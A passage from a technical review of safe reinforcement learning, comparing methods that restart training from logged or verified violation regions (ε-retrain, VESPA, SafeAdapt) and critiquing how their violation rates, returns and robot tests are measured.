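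Handwritten properties did better in earlier work by Marchesini and colleagues, who combined them with one automatically drawn box around each accident in a similar navigation task. In an unseen environment, their policies reached 7.7 targets with a cost of 17.9, while policies trained with a plain cost penalty reached 6.4 targets with a cost of 25.5. They also found that letting the target be anywhere in a box worked better than giving every feature the same width, which supports treating the target's position separately when drawing regions.

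The CROP paper also overstates its results by converting differences in the sampled rate into numbers of collisions. With fixed obstacles, CROP's rate at the end of training was 5.87 percentage points lower than the plain cost penalty's. The paper equates this with 11,740 fewer collisions, which is 5.87% of 200,000 sampled states. The robot never visited most of those states, and some may be impossible combinations of readings. Marchesini and colleagues more accurately describe the same kind of count as unsafe policy decisions.

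In their 2025 journal article, Marzari and colleagues add a probabilistic guarantee to the sampled rate. They report that penalties based on the rate reduced the number of unsafe states agents encountered, on standard benchmarks and in real-world robot navigation. They also report that these agents performed better than agents trained with existing methods.

Hoeffding's inequality shows what a guarantee of this kind can provide. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampled rate differs from the true one by at most

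√( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m )

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.4 percentage points. It holds for any true rate, so it is much looser than the 0.03% limit for a sample with no violations. Both results apply only to the sampled policy, so the program needs a new sample after the next training update.

### Verified rates after ε-retrain

Marzari and colleagues used formal counting to check ε-retrain's navigation policies in three regions they selected from those collected during training. ε-retrain's regions do not include an action, so the researchers specified the lowest forward and turning speeds that would cause a collision and counted the policy as unsafe wherever it exceeded them. The table gives the average violation rates at the end of training, first with restarts and then without.

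| Algorithm | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.007% / 0.012% | 0.011% / 0.017% | 0.22% / 0.59% |
| TRPO | 0.014% / 0.015% | 0.67% / 0.69% | 1% / 0.8% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.006% / 0.013% | 0% / 0.05% | 0.012% / 0.1% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.0004% / 0.00005% | 0.007% / 0.012% | 0.46% / 0.58% |

Restarts gave the lower rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were plain TRPO in region 3 and Lagrangian TRPO in region 1. Lagrangian TRPO's rate in region 1 was eight times as high with restarts, but both rates are tiny, at four in a million with restarts and one in two million without. Restarts most clearly helped the two versions of PPO, whose rates fell by at least a third in every region. For plain TRPO, restarts made almost no difference in regions 1 and 2.

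Formal counting was worth the computation here because 14 of the 24 rates are below 0.03%. At such low rates, a sample of 10,000 states could easily have contained no violations.

The table gives averages over all the runs, without their spread. With 50 runs per method, an average of 1% could mean that every policy fails in 1% of the region, or that one policy fails in half of it and the other 49 never fail. The regions came from the ε-retrain runs, so the agents trained with restarts may have practised in those exact places. A fairer test would include regions from the logs of the agents trained without restarts.

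### Safe actions and safe episodes

These rates measure only the policy's next action, although the ε-retrain paper describes them as probabilities of colliding. A policy can choose a safe action in every state of a region and still crash a few steps later.

Suppose the braking robot is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s. It brakes for one step, which leaves it 1.01 m away at 1.8 m/s, and then coasts into the wall. If the policy brakes everywhere in the region, its violation rate there is still zero. Conversely, a robot that coasts for one step from 1.25 m at the same speed and then brakes fully will stop 5 cm short of the wall, but the coasting step counts as a violation.

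Anisimov and colleagues measured both kinds of safety in two small grid worlds. They call a state critical if at least one available action could cause a violation on the next step. After training a safe agent for a new task, they tested it on the original task and measured the share of critical states in which it chose a safe action and the share of episodes without a violation.

In Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole, agents retrained with ordinary PPO chose safely in 88% of critical states but completed only 10% of episodes safely. Their mistakes were on the route they usually took. In Poisoned Apple, where the agent must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, the retrained agents chose safely in 93% of critical states and completed every episode safely, because they never reached the states where they would have made a mistake.

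The program has to run the policy in the simulator to measure how often episodes starting in a violation region stay safe. The statistical limits are the same as for sampled actions, but full episodes take many more simulation steps. Running 10,000 episodes of 20 steps from one region takes 200,000 steps, as many as the earlier check of all 500 regions with 20 runs each. A sensible compromise is to sample actions in every region and run full episodes only from the regions that matter most. VESPA's verifier avoids this trade-off on small problems because it follows whole sets of states to a chosen horizon.

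### Deciding whether to keep a retrained policy

Training in the regions can fix one failure and create another, so a program should compare each retrained policy with its predecessor before keeping it. König and colleagues make verification the deciding test:

- On CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one only if the verifier proves it safe for at least as many steps. If the old policy is safe for 64 steps, a new one with 64 or 70 is acceptable, but one with 63 is not.
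- On MountainCarContinuous, the new policy must either reach the goal in time from every start or have a strictly higher share of start regions from which the verifier can prove that it does.

The CartPole rule preserves everything already proven, because the number of safe steps applies to all start states. The MountainCarContinuous rule can accept a policy that loses some proven regions. For example, if the number of proven start regions rises from 9,000 to 10,000 out of 16,384, the policy may have gained 1,500 regions and lost 500 that were previously proven safe. A stricter rule could require every proven region to remain proven, but it would reject more policies that are better overall.

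The verifier's false alarms can also affect the decision. A new policy may be safer than the old one but divide the state space in a way that makes the verifier's boxes larger, which lowers the new policy's score. Neither rule includes the return, so a designer who also cares about task performance needs a separate limit on how far the return may fall.

When verification takes too long, the program can compare how often each policy makes unsafe choices in sampled states, but small differences may be due to chance. Suppose the old policy makes 20 unsafe choices in 10,000 sampled states and the new one makes 10 in a separate sample of the same size. The difference is 1.8 standard errors. Testing both policies on the same states gives a clearer answer. If the new policy corrects 12 unsafe choices and introduces 2, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

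#### Restricting the updates in advance

In SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues limit training to parameter values they have already proven safe, so they don't need to reject policies. The method has three steps.

1. List every critical state and its safe actions.
2. Find an interval around each of the network's current parameters, making the intervals as wide as possible while every combination of values inside them remains safe in all the listed states.
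3. Train for the new task with PPO, and after each update move any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

For example, if a parameter starts at 0.40 and its interval runs from 0.35 to 0.45, an update that would raise it to 0.52 raises it only to 0.45.

To prove safety in the second step, the program calculates a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. With k safe actions in a state, the total must exceed k ÷ (k + 1), which is 75% for three safe actions. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1 ÷ (k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the policy's most likely action is safe. The proof assumes that the finished agent always takes its most likely action.

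In ten runs on Frozen Lake, the agents trained with SafeAdapt remained safe in every critical state of the original task and solved the new task every time. Anisimov and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises but does not forbid changes to important parameters. Those agents also solved the new task, but completed only 60% of episodes safely when they returned to the original one. On a larger 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt still preserved safety, with a modest loss of performance on the new task.

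SafeAdapt cannot repair an unsafe policy, because it needs a safe one to start from. Combined with restarts, it could keep the policy safe in a region the agent has already mastered while the agent practises in others, although Anisimov and colleagues tested only changes of task. Their proof requires a finite list of states. A violation region with continuous features contains infinitely many, so the program would have to calculate with intervals for both the states and the parameters. Interval bounds already become looser with each layer of the network, and adding intervals for the states would leave even less room for the policy to change.

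*SPoRt* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee that does not require a list of states. It limits how much more likely the new policy can be to take any action than a safe base policy, and uses that limit to bound the new policy's chance of a violation. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the bound becomes useless for long episodes. If each action can become up to 5% more likely, a particular 100-step episode can become up to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely. With a base policy that fails in 0.01% of episodes, the bound would be about 1.3% for 100 steps and above 100% for 200 steps.

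## Measured effects on violations and returns

Marzari and colleagues ran the largest published test of restarting from violation regions in their training experiments for ε-retrain. They added restarts to four algorithms (PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier) and compared each with its ordinary version on four tasks. They trained 1,600 agents, 50 for each combination of algorithm, version and task.

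| Task | What the agent does | Violation | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Runs forward on one leg | Speed above 0.7402 m/s | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | Runs forward on two legs | Speed above 3.2096 m/s | 25 |
| Power network | Schedules generators to supply three loads | Breaking an operating limit of the grid | 350 |
| Navigation | Drives to random goals without a map | Collision | 20 |

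The cost limits apply only to the versions with a multiplier. Without a multiplier, restarts clearly lowered the cost for both PPO and TRPO on the running tasks and the power network. In navigation, PPO with restarts had fewer collisions and a higher return than ordinary PPO. TRPO finished with nearly the same collision cost with or without restarts, slightly lower without them, but it earned a higher return with them. Marzari and colleagues think TRPO with restarts learned to avoid collisions sooner, which left more of its training for learning to navigate.

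For the algorithms with a multiplier, they report the average share of training steps at which the agent was violating its constraint.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian PPO with restarts | Lagrangian TRPO | Lagrangian TRPO with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power network | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

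These shares probably measure the fraction of training during which the average episode cost was above its limit, not the fraction of steps that broke the rule. If they counted steps, the zeros for HalfCheetah would mean that the runner almost never exceeded the speed limit, and ε-retrain would have had hardly any regions to restart from. If they instead measure training time above the cost limit, an average cost of 26 counts the same as one of 260, because both exceed the limit.

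Restarts lowered the share in six of the eight comparisons, by a lot on the running tasks and only slightly in navigation. On the power network, they raised it by about a third with both algorithms. Marzari and colleagues attribute the increase to retraining the agent while the grid is unstable.

The 2026 extension of ε-retrain also reports faster learning and better adherence to the constraints on running, power and navigation tasks.

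### Why training violations are a misleading measure

Restarts put the agent close to danger on purpose, so its training log can fill with violations even as the policy becomes safer. If v_ord is the violation rate in episodes from ordinary starts and v_reg the rate in episodes from region starts, the log shows

(1 − ε) v_ord + ε v_reg

Suppose two robots have the following collision rates per episode, and the second trained with ε = 0.5.

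| Robot | From ordinary starts | From region starts | In its training log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without restarts | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Trained with restarts | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |

The robot trained with restarts is twice as safe from either kind of start, yet its log shows five times as many collisions.

A declining ε can also make an agent appear to improve when its policy hasn't. If the first robot's policy never changed while ε fell from 1 to 0.5, its logged collision rate would still fall from 40% to 21%.

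Episode length can distort the numbers in the other direction, because a restarted episode that ends after 50 steps has less time to accumulate cost than an ordinary one of 500. In Hopper, where an episode ends when the runner falls over, restarts in awkward positions could produce short episodes with little cost.

The shares in the table appear to cover all training episodes, about 69% of which began in violation regions under the best schedule. The increase on the power network may therefore come partly from where the episodes began. On HalfCheetah, restarts reduced the share to zero even though many episodes began just below the speed limit, which makes that result more convincing.

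Restarted episodes can distort the multiplier in the same way. Suppose the navigation robot averages a cost of 10 in ordinary episodes and 40 in restarted ones. With ε = 0.5, the measured cost is 25, above the limit of 20, so the multiplier rises and makes the policy more cautious even though ordinary episodes are well within the limit. ε-retrain's pseudocode changes only the starting states, so its multiplier presumably uses the cost from all episodes. If so, some of the reduction in violations could come from a stricter effective limit. Updating the multiplier from ordinary episodes alone would avoid this.

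To compare two training methods, the designer should test the finished policies with restarts and random exploration switched off, and count violations from ordinary starts separately from those in a set of regions that is the same for both methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, the designer needs to run each policy for about 2,300 episodes from ordinary starts.

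Violations during training matter in themselves only if they do damage, and a collision in a simulator only uses up computing time. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, trained a real robot arm on tasks such as pushing fragile objects, where a failure requires a person to step in. A learned model predicts failures a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. During training on the real robot, this reduced such failures by 73.1% on average and raised task performance by 11.3%. Starting the arm close to a failure would defeat the purpose of preventing these failures.

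### Lower returns in the running tasks

PPO and TRPO without a multiplier earned substantially less on Hopper and HalfCheetah when they used restarts. Marzari and colleagues warn against reading this as a failure, because an agent that ignores the speed limit earns more than one that respects it.

This explanation is reasonable, but the penalty was probably too small to make staying under the limit worthwhile. In the standard version of HalfCheetah, the reward per step is roughly the speed in m/s. Running at 4 m/s would then earn about 0.8 more per step than running at the limit, while the penalty for speeding is only 0.1. The agents with restarts were therefore doing worse at the objective they were training on. Restarts may have taught them to stay under the limit, or may only have slowed their learning to run fast, since an agent that has barely learned to run also rarely exceeds the limit.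 Comparing their return with what an agent would earn by running just under the limit could help distinguish the two.

The results with a multiplier are easier to interpret because every version kept its average cost within the limit by the end of training. On the running tasks, the ordinary Lagrangian algorithms ended with higher returns than the versions with restarts. Marzari and colleagues suggest that breaking the constraint during training let the ordinary agents explore more and find better ways to run. The distorted multiplier is another possible cause.

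The ε-retrain paper concludes that the method is most useful where the constraint must hold during training. But the method needs a simulator that can be reset to chosen states, and violations in a simulator seldom do harm. For most users, the finished policy matters more than violations during training. On the running tasks, agents trained with restarts ran more slowly and were no better at staying within the cost limit.

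Restarts improved performance on the two more realistic tasks. In navigation, agents with and without restarts ended with similar costs, but those with restarts were better at reaching their goals. On the power network, the ordinary Lagrangian agents did not learn to run the grid efficiently. The agents with restarts eventually did, but they committed more violations during training.

The formal checks of the navigation policies, described in the previous section, also favoured restarts in most regions.

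### The robot test

Marzari and colleagues transferred two navigation policies from the simulator to a real TurtleBot3, one trained with TRPO and one with TRPO plus restarts. They chose TRPO because its two versions had performed similarly at the end of training. For each version, they took the agent that was safer according to formal verification.

The researchers tested agents in several difficult situations, including some with a partly blocked laser scanner. As they had predicted, an agent with little experience of dangerous situations drove straight at its goal and hit an obstacle, while an agent trained with restarts took a longer, safer route.

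The test shows that a policy trained with restarts in simulation can work on a real robot. It gives little evidence of how much the restarts helped, because Marzari and colleagues don't report the number of trials or a collision rate, and one policy per method cannot represent 50 training runs. They also chose situations that would test their prediction, rather than random start and goal positions, which would have shown how often the difference matters in ordinary use.

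### VESPA against the same loop without restarts

Repeated fine-tuning might make a policy safer even without restarts. König and colleagues measured this with a control that ran the same loop but began every training episode from an ordinary starting state. Both versions used the same initial policies, random seeds, verifier, number of training steps per round and rule for accepting a new policy.

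The CartPole experiment had 48 pairs of runs. The initial policies passed verification for 63.8 steps on average. The table shows how many steps each version added.

| Fine-tuning rounds | Gain with restarts | Gain without restarts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 26.6 | 16.0 | 10.6 |
| 11 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 7.5 |

The final averages were at least 92.7 steps with restarts (VESPA) and 85.2 without (the control). The control therefore achieved about three quarters of VESPA's gain (21.4 ÷ 28.9). The choice of start states accounts for the rest, down from half after two rounds. The main benefit was speed, since VESPA reached 85.1 steps after two rounds and the control needed ten.

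The true gap could be larger or smaller than 7.5 steps, because the averages for both versions include runs cut short by the memory limit. If the verifier runs out of memory on a new policy that is already proven for more steps than the old one, the run ends. The steps verified so far count as its result, which is therefore a lower bound. By round seven this had ended 40 of the 48 VESPA runs but only 18 of the control runs, and the control kept improving.

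This problem has less effect on the comparison after three rounds. VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs and behind in 5, and the other 17 were equal or impossible to rank. The pairs are not fully independent, because they come from 12 pretrained policies. If they were, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times.

The experiment used two versions of each policy's tree, one unpruned and one pruned of branches that do not affect its actions. The two versions behave identically at first, but the pruned one has fewer parts for training to adjust. VESPA's final gain exceeded the control's by 11.3 steps with pruned trees but by only 3.6 with unpruned trees. König and colleagues found no systematic effect of pruning, so this gap mostly shows how uncertain the size of VESPA's benefit is.

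The control's gain also comes partly from selection, because the rule for accepting new policies keeps the lucky results of training and discards the unlucky ones. This cannot inflate the reported number of safe steps, because each step is proven safe. But only a third version that always keeps the latest policy would separate the effects of training and selection.

#### MountainCarContinuous

On MountainCarContinuous, the initial policies provably reached the goal in time from 55.7% of the start regions on average. The table shows how many of 60 runs had produced a policy that provably did so from every start.

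| Fine-tuning rounds | With restarts | Without restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | 45 | 32 |
| 4 | 49 | 39 |
| 5 | 53 | 46 |

Most of the improvement again came from further training. By the end, an average of 99.6% of start regions were proven with restarts and 99.2% without. The restarts mainly helped with the last few regions, which a complete proof must include.

Both versions ended with a proof in 42 pairs, only VESPA did in 11, only the control did in 4, and neither did in 3. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so VESPA's final advantage is not firmly established. Across all 60 runs, VESPA also used 150 rounds of fine-tuning, 22% fewer than the control's 193.

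All the restart regions in this task lie within the ordinary starting range, so the experiment measures only the benefit of training more often from starting states not yet proven safe.

### What the CartPole proofs cost

The CartPole policies' average return fell as their verified steps increased, from 496 to 423 with restarts and to 477 without, out of a maximum of 500. On MountainCarContinuous, average return rose from 84 to 92 both with and without restarts, because the reward there is higher for reaching the goal quickly, which the constraint also requires.

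On CartPole, the control's return fell by 19 points and VESPA's fell by 54 points more than that. Fine-tuning episodes stopped at step 200 for both, so the early stop cannot explain the difference. VESPA's agents may have lost more because they spent half of their episodes in unusual states and had less practice at ordinary balancing.

The drop in return was concentrated in some of the runs. The median return with restarts was 492, so the better half of the policies averaged between 492 and 500, and the worse half must have averaged about 350.

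In CartPole, a lower return also means more failures, because the agent earns 1 per step until it breaks the safety constraint. An average return of 423 is 77 below the maximum of 500. A failed episode can lose at most 500, so at least 15% of the test episodes must have failed before step 500. The same calculation gives at least 5% for the control.

The safety requirement covers only the first 200 steps, so these failures do not contradict the proofs. But a designer who wants the pole to stay up for 500 steps might prefer the original policies. The number of verified steps shows how early a failure could happen, not how often failures happen. König and colleagues did not measure how often the fine-tuned policies fail within 200 steps, so it is unclear whether the restarts also made those failures rarer.

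### Restarts before a lost life in Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man experiments of *Where It Breaks*, published in November 2026, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B learned to move through mazes, collecting pellets and avoiding ghosts. The restart experiments gave it the maze as text instead of an image.

Training had seven stages of increasing difficulty, ending with a 15 × 15 maze with four ghosts and 118 pellets. Only in this last stage did the program restart the agent from full game states saved 4 to 32 steps before Pac-Man lost a life. Each restart kept the remaining pellets and lives, and the agent made twelve attempts from the same state so that the training algorithm could compare them.

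These deaths are not violations of a stated safety constraint. The agent has three extra lives and can still win after dying if it collects every pellet. Some of the saved states came from games it went on to win. A designer could add a constraint against touching dangerous ghosts and count each death as a violation, but the study measures completed mazes, so it provides evidence about how restarts affect task performance, not safety.

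From ordinary starts, the untrained model completed none of 96 test games in the final stage. After the earlier stages it completed 57, and the best later version completed 78. Progress was unstable, and in one run the score fell from 77 to 27 within 35 training updates, then rose to 61 five updates later. The experiment had no version without restarts for comparison, so the contribution of the restarts is unknown.

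The study also shows the opposite measurement problem, in which restarts made the agent look better than it was. In one training batch, the agent won all 192 games. Of the 132 restarts in the final stage, 96 began with at most 15 pellets left, including 48 with only one. All 132 came from 11 saved states in three earlier games. The agent had mostly practised finishing games that were nearly over. In the next batch, it won 95% of the final-stage games that began with restarts and 44% of those that began normally.

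If training restarts from states just after the dangerous part of a manoeuvre, few violations will follow, and the training log will look reassuring even if the agent has not learned to get through that part safely.

### Missing comparisons

ε-retrain's experiments compare the complete method with no restarts at all, so they cannot show which part of the method helps. A better experiment would add one part at a time:

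| Version | What it adds | What comparing it with the previous version would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary starts only | – |
| 2 | Restarts from any state the agent recently visited | Whether varied starts help by themselves |
| 3 | Restarts only from exact states logged before violations | Whether it matters that the states are dangerous |
| 4 | A box around each of those states | Whether regions work better than single states |
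| 5 | Merging of similar boxes | Whether merging helps |

Marzari and colleagues tested versions 1 and 5 but not version 2, which would be easy to include because it is the uniform restart method that Tavakoli and colleagues developed in 2018. The closest method in the ε-retrain experiments is the vine variant of TRPO, which achieved results comparable to ordinary TRPO but needed more experience. However, vine uses its restarts to estimate action values, so its results do not show how well version 2 would work.

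The comparison between versions 3 and 4 matters most for designing a training program. Using regions requires choosing a width, restoring states that the agent never visited, and checking for impossible combinations of features. A designer could skip these steps if exact states worked equally well. The power network experiments used a width of zero, which is close to version 3, but they included no agent trained with wider boxes for comparison.

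These experiments would take little computing. Marzari and colleagues report that their 1,600 runs took about 240 hours, or nine minutes each. At that rate, testing versions 2 to 4 with PPO 50 times on each of the four tasks would add 600 runs and take about 90 hours.

Chen and Xie's card game study is a good model for the design. The agents they compared started with identical network weights and trained on the same number of decisions. Both restart versions also used the same share of restarts and the same rule for choosing among saved states, so the two differed only in how they divided restarts among situations. Chen and Xie recorded the extra simulator work separately, because a method that looks better for the same amount of training may need more computing time.

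Nobody has compared regions from a training log with regions from a verifier on the same task, so it is unclear how much VESPA's more computationally intensive search helps in practice. CartPole would be a suitable test, because a program could log the failures of the same initial policies and restart training from those.

No one has compared restarts with other uses of the same states. CROP's penalty is one alternative, and replay is another for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Gros et al. describe giving more weight to states where the policy is far from optimal, either by starting more training episodes there or by sampling them more often from the stored experience. Replay doesn't need a resettable simulator, but it only repeats what the agent has already tried, while a restart lets the agent try a different action and see what follows.
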